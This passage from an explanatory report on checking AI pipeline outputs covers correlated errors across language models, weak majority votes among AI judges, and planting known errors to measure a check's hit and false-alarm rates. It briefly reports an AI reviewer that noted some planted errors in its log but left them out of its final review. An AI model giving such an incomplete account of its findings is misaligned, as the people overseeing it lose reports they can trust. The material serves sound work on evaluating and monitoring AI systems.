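Suppose every system in the council's pipeline has instructions saying that the lamps burn all night, but the council switches them off at midnight. A checker with the same instructions will make the same mistake and agree with the result. Shared training data can cause the same problem less visibly, because models from different companies may have learned the same false figure from the same web pages.

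*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, which probably explains part of this agreement. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies.

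Adding more judges therefore helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even stronger correlation in forecasting. The errors of three models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for people.

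Choosing a different kind of model as the checker helps somewhat. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models and found that checking worked best when the checker and the solver came from different model families. Models tended to accept wrong solutions that resembled their own. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how differently 38 models write by testing how well their answers compressed together. Groups of five dissimilar models gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups chosen at random. Choosing dissimilar models therefore removed about one wrong answer in ten, which is useful, but their errors were still far from independent.

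Repeating the same check may add nothing. Varying the instructions can help more, as Naik and colleagues found with their 12 prompts for checking proofs. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and running the same model three times found no further errors. The best system found 71 of the errors, and all the systems together found 93.

### After an alarm, and after silence

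Since 19 of the 39 alarms in the example are false, automatically rejecting every flagged answer would discard 19 correct ones. An alarm should instead start a search for an error, and someone has to be responsible for following it up. Nobody had that responsibility for the discrepancies in the Mars Climate Orbiter data. AI reviewers can lose warnings too. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best reviewer reported only 27% of the errors that researchers had planted in 115 papers, and it had noted some of the others in its log but left them out of its final review. A pipeline should therefore record each alarm separately and keep it open until someone has explained it.

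The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that an answer is correct. In the example, the check raises no alarm on 961 answers, and 30 of them are wrong, so passing the check lowers the chance that an answer is wrong only from 5% to 3.1%.

Agreement between several AI judges is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the judges can make the same mistakes. Zhou and Lin's three models unanimously accepted 16% of the claims with altered numbers, although a stronger model could tell that those claims were false. If the models had erred independently, they would have unanimously accepted about 5%. A panel of larger models unanimously accepted 21 of 190 false scientific claims.

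A pipeline that runs an extra check only when its judges disagree can't catch errors that all the judges share. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) mentions a system that calls a symbolic solver, a program that applies exact logical rules, when five models split three to two. If all five make the same mistake, the solver never runs. Zhou and Lin instead gave the judges a trusted reference for every claim that the majority had accepted. This cut the share of false numerical claims accepted from 43% to zero, whereas consulting references only after a disagreement left it at 20%.

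The task was easy because those references directly contradicted the false claims. When a simple search program had to find the evidence for scientific claims, the judges accepted about 2% of the false claims instead of 21%, but also only about 30% of the true ones instead of 60%. References can even distract judges. When claims contradicted themselves, judges with references accepted 14% of the false ones, while the majority of the same judges without references accepted 1%. Checking an answer against an outside source therefore shouldn't replace testing whether the answer makes sense by itself.

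### Planting errors

The council can't know its check's hit rate until it tries the check on answers it knows are wrong. It could run the pipeline on past projects with known savings, then plant errors of 20%, 50%, a factor of two and a factor of ten. It should also vary the kind of error, for example by leaving out a district, confusing kilowatts with watts or reporting the saving before costs. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) uses a similar range of error types for research papers, including altered numbers, exaggerated claims and reversed trends.

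Some of these errors should be planted near the start of the pipeline. A number changed only in the final summary will contradict the rest of the report, so a careful reader can find the error by comparing the two. A wrong lamp count in the first step makes everything after it consistently wrong, so that comparison won't reveal it. Early errors are arguably the more important case for a top-level check, though this advice rests on reasoning rather than a comparison of planting errors early and late.

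Detection rates broken down by the size and kind of error are more informative than one average. Zubeldia and colleagues graded their errors from subtle, such as a small change in a decimal, to blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. Most systems found more of the blatant errors, but the three best still found 57% to 73% of the subtle ones. The models found nearly all of the errors in Litvak's first set, so he made harder ones, partly by deleting text. All seven errors that no system found were omissions. In one paper, he had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the possibility of unreported measures.

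The test must also include correct answers, or a checker that flags everything will look perfect. Litvak did not measure false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues did, by including copies of published papers without planted errors, but published papers have faults of their own, so some objections to these copies may be valid. Skepthical raised 106 objections to 15 such copies, and the judges ruled only about three of the objections clearly false. The council can measure false alarms more easily if it knows the true savings from its past projects.

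Small tests give imprecise estimates. With 50 planted errors of one kind, a measured hit rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If the measured false-alarm rate is 2% on 200 correct answers, the true rate could easily be 1% or 4%, which in the example means about 10 or 38 false alarms instead of 19.

To learn what the top-level check adds, the council should run both checks on the same planted errors and count those that only the top-level check finds. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the instructions. The 12 prompts in the study by Naik and colleagues were developed for one model. Using them, a smaller model from the same family flagged 137 of the 140 faulty proofs, but a model from another family flagged only 90.
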